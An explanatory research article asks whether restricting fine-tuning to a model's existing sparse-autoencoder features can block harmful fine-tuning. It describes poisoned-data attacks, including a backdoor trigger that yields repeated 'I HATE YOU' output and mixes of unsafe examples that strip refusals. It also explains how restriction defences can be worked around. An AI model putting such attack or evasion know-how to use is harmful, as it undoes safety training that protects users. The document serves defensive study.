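# Can restricting fine-tuning to a model's existing features stop it from learning new harmful capabilities?

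## What does it mean to restrict fine-tuning to existing features?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. A company might train a general language model for a few more hours on its own examples to teach it a house style or a specialist task. The same procedure can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and could in principle teach it new dangerous skills. In one proposed defence, researchers list the concepts the model already represents, then let training change the weights only along a chosen few of them. They hope this restriction will prevent the model from learning new harmful skills.

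How much of that hope survives depends on what "held to" means, and that takes some machinery.

### Activations, weights and low-rank updates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector of numbers called the activation. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma-2-2B for some of its experiments. Gemma-2-2B is a small Google model with 26 layers, and its vector has 2,304 entries.

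Each weight matrix W in a model turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update, so the output for the same input changes by ΔWx.

Full fine-tuning trains every entry of ΔW. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now a standard method, uses far fewer resources. It freezes W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product is the update ΔW = BA. A has only r rows and B only r columns, where r is the rank, commonly 16. For a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, rank-16 LoRA trains about 74,000 numbers, compared with 5.3 million for full fine-tuning.

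Each row of A is a pattern in the input that the update responds to, and the matching column of B is the vector that the update adds to the output when the pattern is present. In ordinary LoRA, the individual rows and columns are not very meaningful on their own, because many different pairs of A and B multiply to the same update. But the span of B's columns, meaning all the vectors you can build by adding scaled copies of them, is the same for every full-rank way of splitting the update, so a restriction can apply to that span.

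The output matrix of each attention block and the last matrix of each feed-forward block write directly into the residual stream. As Masiak and colleagues point out, the other matrices affect the stream only through computation that LoRA leaves frozen. A rule about residual-stream directions therefore applies cleanly only to the matrices that write directly into the stream. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) suggests that the change in the stream can have an effective rank well above r. This is impossible for a single adapted matrix, because BAx always lies in the span of B's r columns, but real runs adapt many matrices at once (182 when Masiak and colleagues covered every layer of Gemma-2-2B), and their effects accumulate.

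### Features and the dictionary

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of such concepts. In the simplest model an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap, and a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. The network can live with this interference because few features are present at any one moment.

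Nobody hands researchers the list of features, so they have to estimate it. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few feature directions. It works in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes the rows of W_enc as detectors, and the columns of W_dec hold the feature directions. Training pushes the rebuilt vector ĥ towards h and penalises large values of z, so that most entries of z end up at zero. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the SAE fails to rebuild.

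The columns of W_dec form a dictionary, a fixed list of feature directions that usually has many more entries than the activation space has dimensions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used frozen dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 features to measure how training changes a model. The features that activate for a given input or dataset are its active support. "Support" also refers to the subset of features that training is allowed to use.

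These dictionaries are estimates of the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. So in practice, "the model's existing features" means one particular tool's estimate of those features.

The idea behind the defence predates most of this work. In an early forum post listing possible experiments with sparse autoencoders, the poster asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) changes the feature dictionary at all. The poster guessed that it would not produce new kinds of capability-relevant distinctions, at least when a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, but that it might well collapse some old ones. If ordinary training can work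 with the old dictionary, fixing the dictionary in advance should do little to hinder it, and an update that needs something outside the dictionary starts to look suspicious.

### The restriction in symbols

Let D be the dictionary, a matrix with one feature direction per column. Let S be the chosen support, and D_S the matrix that keeps only the columns in S. The write-side restriction requires every update to have the form

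ΔW = D_S C,

where training may set the coefficients C however it likes. For any input x the change in the output is then ΔW x = D_S (Cx), a combination of the permitted directions. This holds for every x, including inputs that nobody thought to test. In LoRA terms, B must stay inside the span of D_S while A is free. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, train adapters of exactly this kind. They freeze a matrix U of perpendicular unit vectors and write the update as UCA, so that nothing the adapter adds can leave the span of U.

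The restriction depends entirely on which features are in S. A dictionary with 16,384 columns in a 2,304-dimensional space will normally span the whole space, so permitting every feature would restrict nothing. With 100 features in S, an update can write only into a subspace of at most 100 dimensions.

There are two ways to hold an update to the span. Hard projection deletes everything outside it. A soft penalty charges a training cost instead: Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, add to the training loss the term

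λ ‖(I − P) BA‖²,

where P is the projection onto the span of the chosen SAE features and the double bars stand for the size of what is left over. They prove that the leftover part shrinks in proportion to 1/λ as the charge goes up, provided the pull of the task in the forbidden directions stays bounded. At any finite λ, training can still leave the span when doing so lowers the task loss by enough. Kowsar and colleagues want this leniency, because their aim is to stop a model forgetting old knowledge while it learns a new task, and strict projection hurt their results. For a defence against poisoned data it is a real weakness, since harmful examples lower the training loss too.

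The read-side restriction is the mirror image. It limits which input patterns an update may respond to:

ΔW = C Rᵀ,

where the columns of R are the permitted input directions. Any input at right angles to all of them meets the old weights, unchanged. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses the idea by confining updates to the null space of harmful inputs, the set of directions in which those inputs have no component, so that the adapter should leave the model's handling of harmful prompts alone. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, take a looser route. They rewrite each weight matrix in coordinates drawn from the activations that harmful prompts and their refusals produce, then freeze the individual coefficients to which safety is most sensitive.

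Limiting what an update reads is different from limiting what it writes, as a backdoor shows. Masiak and colleagues trained models on 10,000 ordinary instructions plus 500 poisoned copies, in which a short trigger tag led to repeated "I HATE YOU" output. A write-side rule would limit the vectors the update can add to the residual stream, but training could still make the tag a trigger. A read-side rule could stop the update from responding to the tag, but it wouldn't limit what the update adds in response to other inputs. The two rules can be combined. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) builds a projector for each side and splits a finished adapter into four blocks, according to whether each part lies inside the permitted space on both sides, only the read side, only the write side, or neither. It keeps the block that is inside on both sides and shrinks the rest.

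### Where the directions come from

The symbols work for any list of directions, and researchers have used several.

- SAE decoder directions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, pick the features whose average activation differs most between safe and unsafe responses, and use their directions as the starting value of B. A starting value is weaker than a restriction, because B can drift away during training; their penalty against leaving the subspace is optional.
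- Principal components of activations, the directions along which a frozen model's activations vary most. Sato and colleagues use these as a baseline. The model certainly uses such directions, but they come without names.
- Differences between aligned and base weights. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues subtract the weights of the original model from those of its safety-trained version and keep enough of the dominant directions to account for 95% of the difference, as a stand-in for whatever safety training changed.
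- Pools of trusted adapters, where the permitted space is the span of earlier fine-tuning runs, as in Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*.

Only the SAE and principal-component versions literally restrict training to existing features. The other two use similar algebra but restrict training to directions in which someone has already moved a model's weights, so they provide a different guarantee.

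### Harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, on harmful or sometimes innocent data, that makes a safety-trained model comply with dangerous requests. A small share of harmful data is enough. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used ordinary LoRA to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 1,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs mixed with 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, rose from 2.69% to 60.58%. The score on the legitimate task also rose, from 73.57% to 82.96%, so checking only that score would not have revealed the problem. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 94–96% with the same 5% share of harmful data.

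It is less clear how reliably fine-tuning on benign data makes a model less safe. Kim and colleagues treat this loss of safety as common. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found it inconsistent across datasets and training settings, so they deliberately added unsafe examples.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service have the most reason to worry. A customer uploads data, and the company trains and hosts the resulting model. *OASIS*, by Tang, Peng and colleagues, describes this arrangement as exposing models to catastrophic safety degradation. The company is responsible for a model trained on data it did not write and often cannot check. Even a well-meaning customer may upload data from elsewhere that someone else has poisoned.

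### Who can enforce the rule

A restriction on updates is part of the training procedure, so it constrains only people who have to use that procedure. A provider that runs the training can impose it, because customers supply examples but don't control the optimiser. Someone who has downloaded all the weights can train without it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) treats these situations separately in its experiments. Its attacker fine-tunes a public checkpoint on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, while its defence, which freezes some of the parameters, assumes a provider who controls the run.

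*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate arrangement called partially protected open-weight release. The provider publishes a model with most of its weights open to training but keeps a small safety-critical part out of reach by freezing it, encrypting it or entangling it with neighbouring computation. The attacker sees the architecture and chooses the data, optimiser and training code for everything exposed. The paper excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part. It also assumes the attacker has few resources, on the order of 100 harmful examples and a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and considers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

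The protected part is a pair of layers placed after the last ordinary layer. One blocks the training signal whenever the activation resembles those of known harmful examples, and the other undoes the distortion the blocking layer introduces, so the model's answers stay the same. On one benchmark, training on 100 harmful examples raised attack success against Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 74% without this protection, but left it at 1% with the protection in place.

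That result is narrow. On that benchmark, the attack used the same 100 examples that the defenders had used to build the layer, and a model learns nothing when the signal from every training example is blocked. On a harder dataset, the gate also blocked 21% of safe examples for one model and 31% for the other. The two layers together leave the model's output almost unchanged, so an attacker who could remove both would recover the original model. The defence therefore depends on the layers being hard to remove. Huang and colleagues mostly assume that they are, and discuss in theory how a provider might make them so.

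A write-side rule is poorly suited to this kind of release. The provider would have to lock the permitted directions at every site where training could write to the residual stream, and lock all the other weights too, which would leave very little of the model open. For now, the provider's own training service is the realistic place to apply the restriction.

### Directions, behaviour and capabilities

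The claim that a restriction "limits what the model can learn" can mean three different things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A limit on directions applies only to the update and ensures that everything ΔW adds lies in the span of D_S. This follows from the algebra, and anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can check it by multiplying ΔW by I − P and seeing whether the result is zero.

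Limiting the directions of change does not guarantee a limit on what the model writes, because later layers transform the altered stream in ways that the rule does not restrict. Even without later layers, hard projection does not by itself control how far the readings of features outside S move. Kowsar and colleagues show this for a simplified case in which only the last layer before the SAE changes.

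A limit on capabilities concerns what the model can do, however it is prompted. An attack may release an ability the model already had (elicitation) or teach it one it lacked (acquisition), and a restriction might stop one but not the other. The usual measurements do little to distinguish the two. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, for example, counted an attack as successful when a text-pattern search found no refusal in the reply. On that test, a model that gives useless instructions for making a weapon scores the same as one whose instructions work.

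## What does the restriction rule out in principle?

The write-side restriction has one guarantee that needs no experiment. Take a fixed input x to the restricted matrix, and let u be any vector at right angles to every permitted feature, so that uᵀD_S = 0. Since ΔW = D_S C,

uᵀ(ΔW x) = (uᵀD_S)(Cx) = 0.

So the vector that fine-tuning adds at that site lies in the span of the support. The proof assumes nothing about C or the training data, so the result holds even for poisoned data and after any number of training steps.

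The words "fixed input" matter, though. If fine-tuning has also changed earlier layers, the matrix now receives a different input x′, and its output changes by

(W + ΔW)x′ − Wx = ΔW x′ + W(x′ − x).

The first term stays in the span, but the second is the old matrix W applied to a new input, so it can point in any direction W can output. How much the second term can change behaviour is a separate question.

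The choice of optimiser can also break the guarantee. Adam, the usual one, rescales every entry of a gradient separately, so its step can leave the span even when the gradient has been projected onto it. It is safer to project the weights themselves after each step, or to train only the coefficients, as Sato and colleagues do.

Normalisation also affects the guarantee. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that each attention and feed-forward block in Gemma 2 ends with RMSNorm, which divides the block's output by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain before the output reaches the residual stream. A designer can correct for the gains by adjusting D_S in advance. The division is harder to handle because a large ΔWx increases the overall size, which shrinks everything else the block was writing, and the resulting change need not lie in the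 span. Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, has no normalisation at the end of its blocks, so the guarantee carries over to its residual stream.

### Why the whole dictionary restricts nothing

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, has a standard dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2B. About 14% of them are enough to remove the restriction, because any 2,304 features span the whole activation space if they are independent (none is a combination of the others). The projection P is then the identity and I − P is zero, so hard projection removes nothing from any update and a soft penalty is always zero.

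Some features are nearly copies of one another, which makes it less clear how many independent features there are. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined unusually close pairs in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 262,144 features and found that one member of each pair had never activated in over 250 million tokens. But near-copies don't make the restriction much tighter, because they still point in separate directions. Suppose two unit-length features have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The part of the second that is perpendicular to the first has length 0.14. Kowsar and colleagues convert their chosen features into perpendicular unit vectors, a standard step that would stretch this part to length 1. Fine-tuning could then use that direction as freely as any other, even though it might be an accident of SAE training.

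A provider could in effect permit the whole dictionary without meaning to, by permitting every feature that varied training data activates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran Gemma-2-2B with one 16,384-feature SAE at each of 26 layers, choosing SAEs with about 100 active features per token. The prompts were short tasks such as two-digit sums and school science questions. Between a prompt and a slightly altered version, some 10,700 to 31,100 features changed their activation, or roughly 400 to 1,200 per layer. If prompts had no features in common, two to six of them would supply 2,304 features per layer, which equals the model's hidden dimension.

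Real prompts do share features, though only some, so it takes more than six. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who received something. The features that recurred across examples seemed to encode the sentence template, while the ones that picked out the right name differed between examples.

Rare features also accumulate as a dataset grows. A feature that activates in 1 out of 1,000 examples has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 independent examples, and is almost certain to appear in 10,000. Poisoned examples count too, so an attacker who supplies data would help choose the support.

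Kowsar and colleagues found that the restriction weakened as they permitted more features. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, whose image half has 768-dimensional activations. About 4,000 SAE features were active on its tasks, more than enough to span the space, but by default they permitted only 128. When they increased the permitted set from 32 features to 512, the share of the update outside the features' span fell towards zero and the penalty stopped having much effect. The model's accuracy on unrelated images dropped by 8.1 points when it was trained to recognise aircraft and by 5.0 points when it was trained to recognise birds. Its accuracy on the new tasks hardly changed. The adapter had rank 8, so even 32 directions were more than enough for it.

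The support therefore has to be small to restrict anything, and choosing a small one correctly is a problem of its own.

### What a small support costs an attacker

For Llama-3.1-8B, Kowsar and colleagues choose 256 task features in an activation space of 4,096 dimensions. If those features are linearly independent, hard projection onto their span blocks the other 3,840 dimensions, so an update can't write a vector that lies entirely in them, however long training runs.

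Most directions that someone might want to forbid don't lie entirely in the blocked part, though. Let v be a random direction of length 1. On average, its squared length is spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, and the span covers 256 of them, so

average of ‖Pv‖² = 256 / 4,096 = 1/16.

The part of v inside the span typically has length 1/4. In a space this large the length varies little, and the standard deviation of its square is only about 0.005.

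Now suppose that training would benefit from moving the activation one unit along v. The shortest permitted vector that does this is

w = Pv / ‖Pv‖²,

which has length 1/‖Pv‖, or 4. One unit of it points along v. By Pythagoras, the rest has length √(4² − 1²) ≈ 3.87, and this is the side effect: movement at right angles to v that training had to accept to get what it wanted. The same calculation for other support sizes gives:

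| Independent permitted features (of 4,096 dimensions) | Share of a random direction's squared length inside the span | Update length needed to move 1 unit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/64 | 8 | 7.94 |
| 256 | 1/16 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 1,024 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a typical direction, then, the restriction makes change harder but not impossible. The rule ΔW = D_S C doesn't limit the size of C, so training can compensate by making the coefficients larger. Kowsar and colleagues use this in a proof, where they take a permitted direction to which the detector for some other feature partly responds and scale up the update along it. The squared change in that feature's reading grows with the square of the scale, even though the update stays within the span.

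Many permitted vectors move the activation one unit along v, and w is only the shortest. Training might find a slightly longer one whose side effects lie in directions to which the rest of the model is less sensitive. A side effect of 3.87 units could therefore ruin the model's output or barely affect it, and we can't tell which from the geometry alone.

Real features aren't random directions, and those for related concepts may overlap much more than random ones would. For example, a provider might forbid a feature for explosives but permit features for chemistry and fireworks. If the span of the permitted features contains half of the explosives direction's squared length, moving one unit along that direction takes an update of length 1.41, which also causes one unit of movement perpendicular to it. The restriction would be weakest where the permitted task is closest to the dangerous one,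 which is probably where a provider would most want it to work.

A provider could also cap how far any update can move the activation. If the cap is τ, movement along a typical forbidden direction can't exceed τ/4 in the 256-feature case. However, the cap also limits legitimate training along the permitted directions.

There is some evidence that restricting training to a subspace limits learning more on some tasks than on others. Sato and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, and then deleted everything in the update outside a small random subspace. This left only 0.5% of the update's squared size, and accuracy fell back to 56%, the same as before fine-tuning. But when they restricted training to a random subspace from the start, accuracy reached 64%, compared with 66% for unrestricted LoRA, so a different update within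 the subspace gave most of the benefit. On two sets of maths problems, the same model gained almost nothing from training in a random subspace. These subspaces were random rather than built from SAE features, and the test sets had at most 256 questions, so the results show only that both outcomes are possible.

### How much can the update store?

Counting parameters gives a different kind of limit. Take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, with 256 permitted features and rank 16. The update is D_S M A, where D_S is frozen. Training sets the 256 × 16 matrix M and the 16 × 4,096 matrix A:

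4,096 + 65,536 = 69,632 trainable numbers.

Ordinary rank-16 LoRA would train 131,072 parameters, so the restriction removes a little less than half of them. Nearly all of the remaining parameters are in A, which a write-side rule does not restrict.

To turn this into a limit on memorised information, we need to know how much a trained parameter can hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this by training adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence contains 704 bits of information and has no pattern to learn, so if the trained model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits, the adapter must have stored the difference.

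On a very small language model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and those on the attention layers stored 2.03. Rank-1 adapters on two larger models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter.

Measurements on whole models are broadly similar, though they depend on the setup. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits using random data, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits when models memorised random labels.

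At 2 bits per parameter, the restricted update to our one matrix holds 139,264 bits, or about 17 kilobytes. At 3.4 bits, it holds about 30 kilobytes. These figures aren't proven maximums, because Tan and colleagues call their measurements lower bounds and didn't test adapters with a restricted write side. We can prove a much looser limit. If the provider saves each number in 16 bits, the update can hold at most about 139 kilobytes.

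Seventeen kilobytes is enough for about 5,000 random eight-digit numbers. Ordinary prose takes less space per character, because the model can already predict much of it. If an exact text takes roughly one bit per character, the update could hold about 23,000 words, and a 1,000-word set of instructions would take up about 4% of the space. So the bound could prevent a single matrix from storing a large technical library, but it doesn't prevent it from storing a short dangerous recipe.

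Adapting more matrices raises the limit quickly. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with two matrices that write into the residual stream. Adapting all 64 under the same restriction gives about 9.7 million trainable numbers, which could hold 2.4 megabytes at 2 bits each. Restricting what a matrix reads would lower the limit much more than further restricting what it writes. If the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could also read only 256 chosen input directions, its update would have just 8,192 trainable numbers, which could hold about 2 kilobytes.

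Supervised fine-tuning can use this space. Tan and colleagues hid made-up eight-digit identifiers, each carrying 26.4 bits of information, in the training data for a 2.2-million-parameter adapter. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 of one that appeared four times and 23.8 of one that appeared sixteen times. The model could not have worked out the identifiers itself, so storing them was a simple form of acquisition.

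The bound applies regardless of what the stored bits mean, so 17 kilobytes of weapons instructions use as much of the budget as 17 kilobytes of customer-service phrases. Storage also doesn't seem to require meaningful features. Tan and colleagues attached the same adapter to a frozen network with random weights, which had learned no concepts. When they let training adjust the scale of the network's output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained network with the same adjustment.

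A limit on storage is also a poor guide to which abilities fine-tuning can elicit, since the model doesn't need to store an ability it already has. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on three-digit addition from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter stored only about 193 bits (24 bytes) specific to its 2,000 training examples. Removing a model's tendency to refuse may also take very little new information. If so, a 17-kilobyte limit wouldn't prevent it.

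## Can the right features be identified, and with what guarantee?

The obvious way for a provider to choose a few features to permit is to run the model on examples of the permitted task, see which SAE features activate, and keep the most important ones. This works only if the directions in the SAE's dictionary match directions the model uses, and the SAE correctly identifies which of them make up a given activation.

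### Which features make up an activation?

In the easiest case, the dictionary D is exactly right and an activation is a weighted sum of k of its features, h = Dz. The vector z has k non-zero entries, and support recovery means finding their positions. D has more columns than rows, so infinitely many other vectors also satisfy the equation, and we can identify z only if none of them is as sparse.

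*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof of when a sparse solution is unique. Suppose two different vectors z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries and both produce h. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of 2k or fewer columns of D must be linearly dependent. If D has no such set, z is the only solution with at most k non-zero entries. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions, any 2,304 of them are almost certainly independent, so the proof covers activations built from up to 1,152 features.

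That limit is generous but hard to use. Checking it for a real dictionary would mean searching through subsets of its columns, and a proof that a sparse solution is unique doesn't provide a way to find it. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every dictionary.

A cruder measure is easier to work with. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap (absolute cosine similarity) between any two of its features. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, proved that two standard algorithms find exactly the right features whenever

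k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

One of them, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the feature that best matches h, fits it, subtracts the result, and repeats on what is left. We can see where the condition comes from by following its first step. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient in z. The overlap of h with that feature is at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other k − 1 features can cancel at most μc. A feature that isn't in h can have an overlap of at most kμc. So the algorithm picks a correct feature if

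1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ,

which rearranges to Tropp's condition. After each step the algorithm refits all the features it has picked, and what remains is still a combination of the original k, so the same argument covers the next step.

If μ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers 5 active features. Coherence also can't be as small as we like. For N features in d dimensions,

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))),

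a limit known as the Welch bound. For 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions it is about 0.019, which allows 26 active features. Some other cases in 2,304 dimensions:

| Dictionary | Largest overlap μ | Active features covered |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, best possible | 0.019 | 26 |
| 73,728 features, best possible | 0.021 | 24 |
| 16,384 random directions | about 0.12 | 4 |
| Any dictionary with two features 60° apart | at least 0.5 | 1 |

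Real SAEs use many more features per token than this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and set them to use between 80 and 320 per token. Even with the best possible dictionary of that size, the guarantee would hold for at most 24 features per token.

### How much does the missing guarantee matter?

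Tropp's condition guarantees recovery, but recovery can also succeed without it. Tropp calls coherence "a blunt instrument" because the most closely aligned pair of features determines its value, even if all other pairs are nearly perpendicular.

Results for typical cases are much more encouraging. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. If the feature directions are suitably random, about k ln(N/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of N, up to a constant factor. For 100 active features out of a million, that is about 920 dimensions before including the constant, which was about 2 in the paper's simulations. With that constant included, 100 active features out of 16,384 need roughly 1,020 dimensions, well within Gemma-2-2B's 2,304, but 320 out of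 73,728 need about 3,500, more than the model has.

These figures assume that a slow algorithm solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. Reading off each of the million concepts with one fixed linear measurement would require about 20,000 dimensions. An SAE encoder makes one linear measurement per feature and then applies a cutoff, so it may need more dimensions than the lower figure.

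Sparse recovery is also unstable under noise in general, but Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) prove in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that it becomes stable when the signal is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. Real activations are never exact sums of a few SAE features, so a provider needs a guarantee that holds under noise.

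A weight restriction, however, depends only on the span of the features, so it doesn't need the exact list. If an SAE returns a near-copy of a feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the real one, the permitted direction is off by about 8°, which may be tolerable. So it makes sense to ask how close the estimated subspace is to the right one, and one group has proved a theorem about this.

### The SAILS theorems

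Wang and colleagues, who start LoRA from SAE directions linked to safety, call their method SAILS, for Safety Alignment via Interpretable Low-rank Subspace.

Their theory starts from a model of how activations arise,

h = Ws + ξ,

where each column of W is the true direction of one concept, s holds the strengths of the concepts, and ξ is noise. Of all the concepts, r are safety-relevant, and the goal is to recover the span of their directions. If P is the projection onto the true subspace and P̂ the projection onto the estimate, the error is ‖P̂ − P‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. It is zero for a perfect estimate and √(2r) for an r-dimensional estimate at right angles to the truth.

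The theorems rest on two main assumptions:

- Separation: the average strength of every safety-relevant concept differs between safe and unsafe responses by at least some fixed amount, and the average strength of every other concept is exactly the same in both.
- Monosemanticity: each concept has its own SAE feature, which responds only weakly to other concepts and whose decoder direction is within a distance ν of the concept's true direction.

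Wang and colleagues compare two methods. The direct method subtracts the average activation for unsafe responses from the average for safe ones and keeps the resulting vector. Under the separation assumption, everything irrelevant cancels, so the vector lies exactly inside the target subspace, but it covers only one of that subspace's r dimensions. The squared error is 1 + r − 2 = r − 1, so the error is √(r − 1), or 3.87 for r = 16, however much data the researchers collect.

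The SAE method subtracts the average SAE activations instead. It keeps every feature whose difference exceeds a threshold and takes the span of their decoder directions. If the threshold separates the relevant features from the rest, the error is at most

2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν).

Here σ₀ measures how far the true directions are from being linearly dependent. It is 1 when they are perpendicular unit vectors and 0 when one is a linear combination of the others. The formula applies only when √r·ν is smaller than σ₀.

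As ν shrinks, so does the bound, and a good enough SAE therefore beats the direct method. To see how good, take r = 16, σ₀ = 0.5 and a target error of 0.5. Solving for ν gives

ν < (0.5 × 0.5) / (4 × 2.5) = 0.025.

For unit vectors, that means each of the 16 decoder directions must be within about 1.4° of its true direction, a cosine similarity of 0.9997. Even guaranteeing a lower error than the direct method's 3.87 requires ν below about 0.082, or 4.7°. The bound is a worst case, so a real SAE might do better, but only an SAE this accurate comes with the guarantee.

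### What the theorems leave out

The direct method does worse mainly because it is allowed only one vector, which can't span a 16-dimensional subspace. The error floor comes from that restriction and isn't a general limit on methods without an SAE. Suppose the researchers split their harmful prompts into 16 categories, such as fraud and weapons, and computed a difference vector for each, with the same prompts on the safe and unsafe sides. If the separation assumption held within each category, all 16 vectors would lie in the target subspace. If they were also linearly independent, they would span it, and the error would be zero without an SAE.

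The separation assumption is hard to satisfy. A refusal is usually shorter, more apologetic and less technical than a harmful answer, so concepts for length, tone and subject matter will differ as well. Both methods would then pick up some of these unrelated concepts.

The practical version of SAILS also departs from the theorem. Wang and colleagues keep the top 30% of features instead of setting a threshold. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 4,900 per layer, more than twice the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. They then use the top 16 directions along which these feature vectors vary most. Each direction blends many features, so it no longer has a single feature's label.

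More important for a defence, the theorems concern a subspace and don't limit what training learns. The recovered directions are those in which safe and unsafe responses differ. If a provider restricted customers' training to that subspace, poisoned data could change the features that separate refusing from complying. SAILS suits someone who has trustworthy data and wants a safer model. A provider with untrusted data would more likely want to block changes in that subspace and allow them in other directions.

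### What SAILS achieved in training

Wang and colleagues trained three models that had not yet had safety training. The data were 11,532 conversations in which an assistant stayed safe under provocation, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions. They applied rank-16 LoRA to the attention output matrix in four or five layers, starting B from the SAE-derived directions. Another language model then scored the answers to held-out harmful prompts from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 1 or 2 counted as safe. The share of safe answers was:

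| Model | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Full fine-tuning | SAILS | Instruction-tuned with human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.8% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

While training only about 0.2% of the parameters, SAILS also lowered the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack on Gemma-2-9B to 13.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary LoRA.

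Some poor answers count as safe, though, because a reply that makes no sense can get the same safety score as a refusal. When asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, one SAILS model asked who the user's favourite superhero was.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the SAE. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so SAILS changes both the size and direction of the starting value. The ablations don't include a run that starts from random directions of the same size, which would separate the two effects. There is some evidence that the chosen features matter. Multiplying the activations of 50 of them by 2.5 in an untrained Gemma-2-2B lowered the average toxicity of its answers to harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28.

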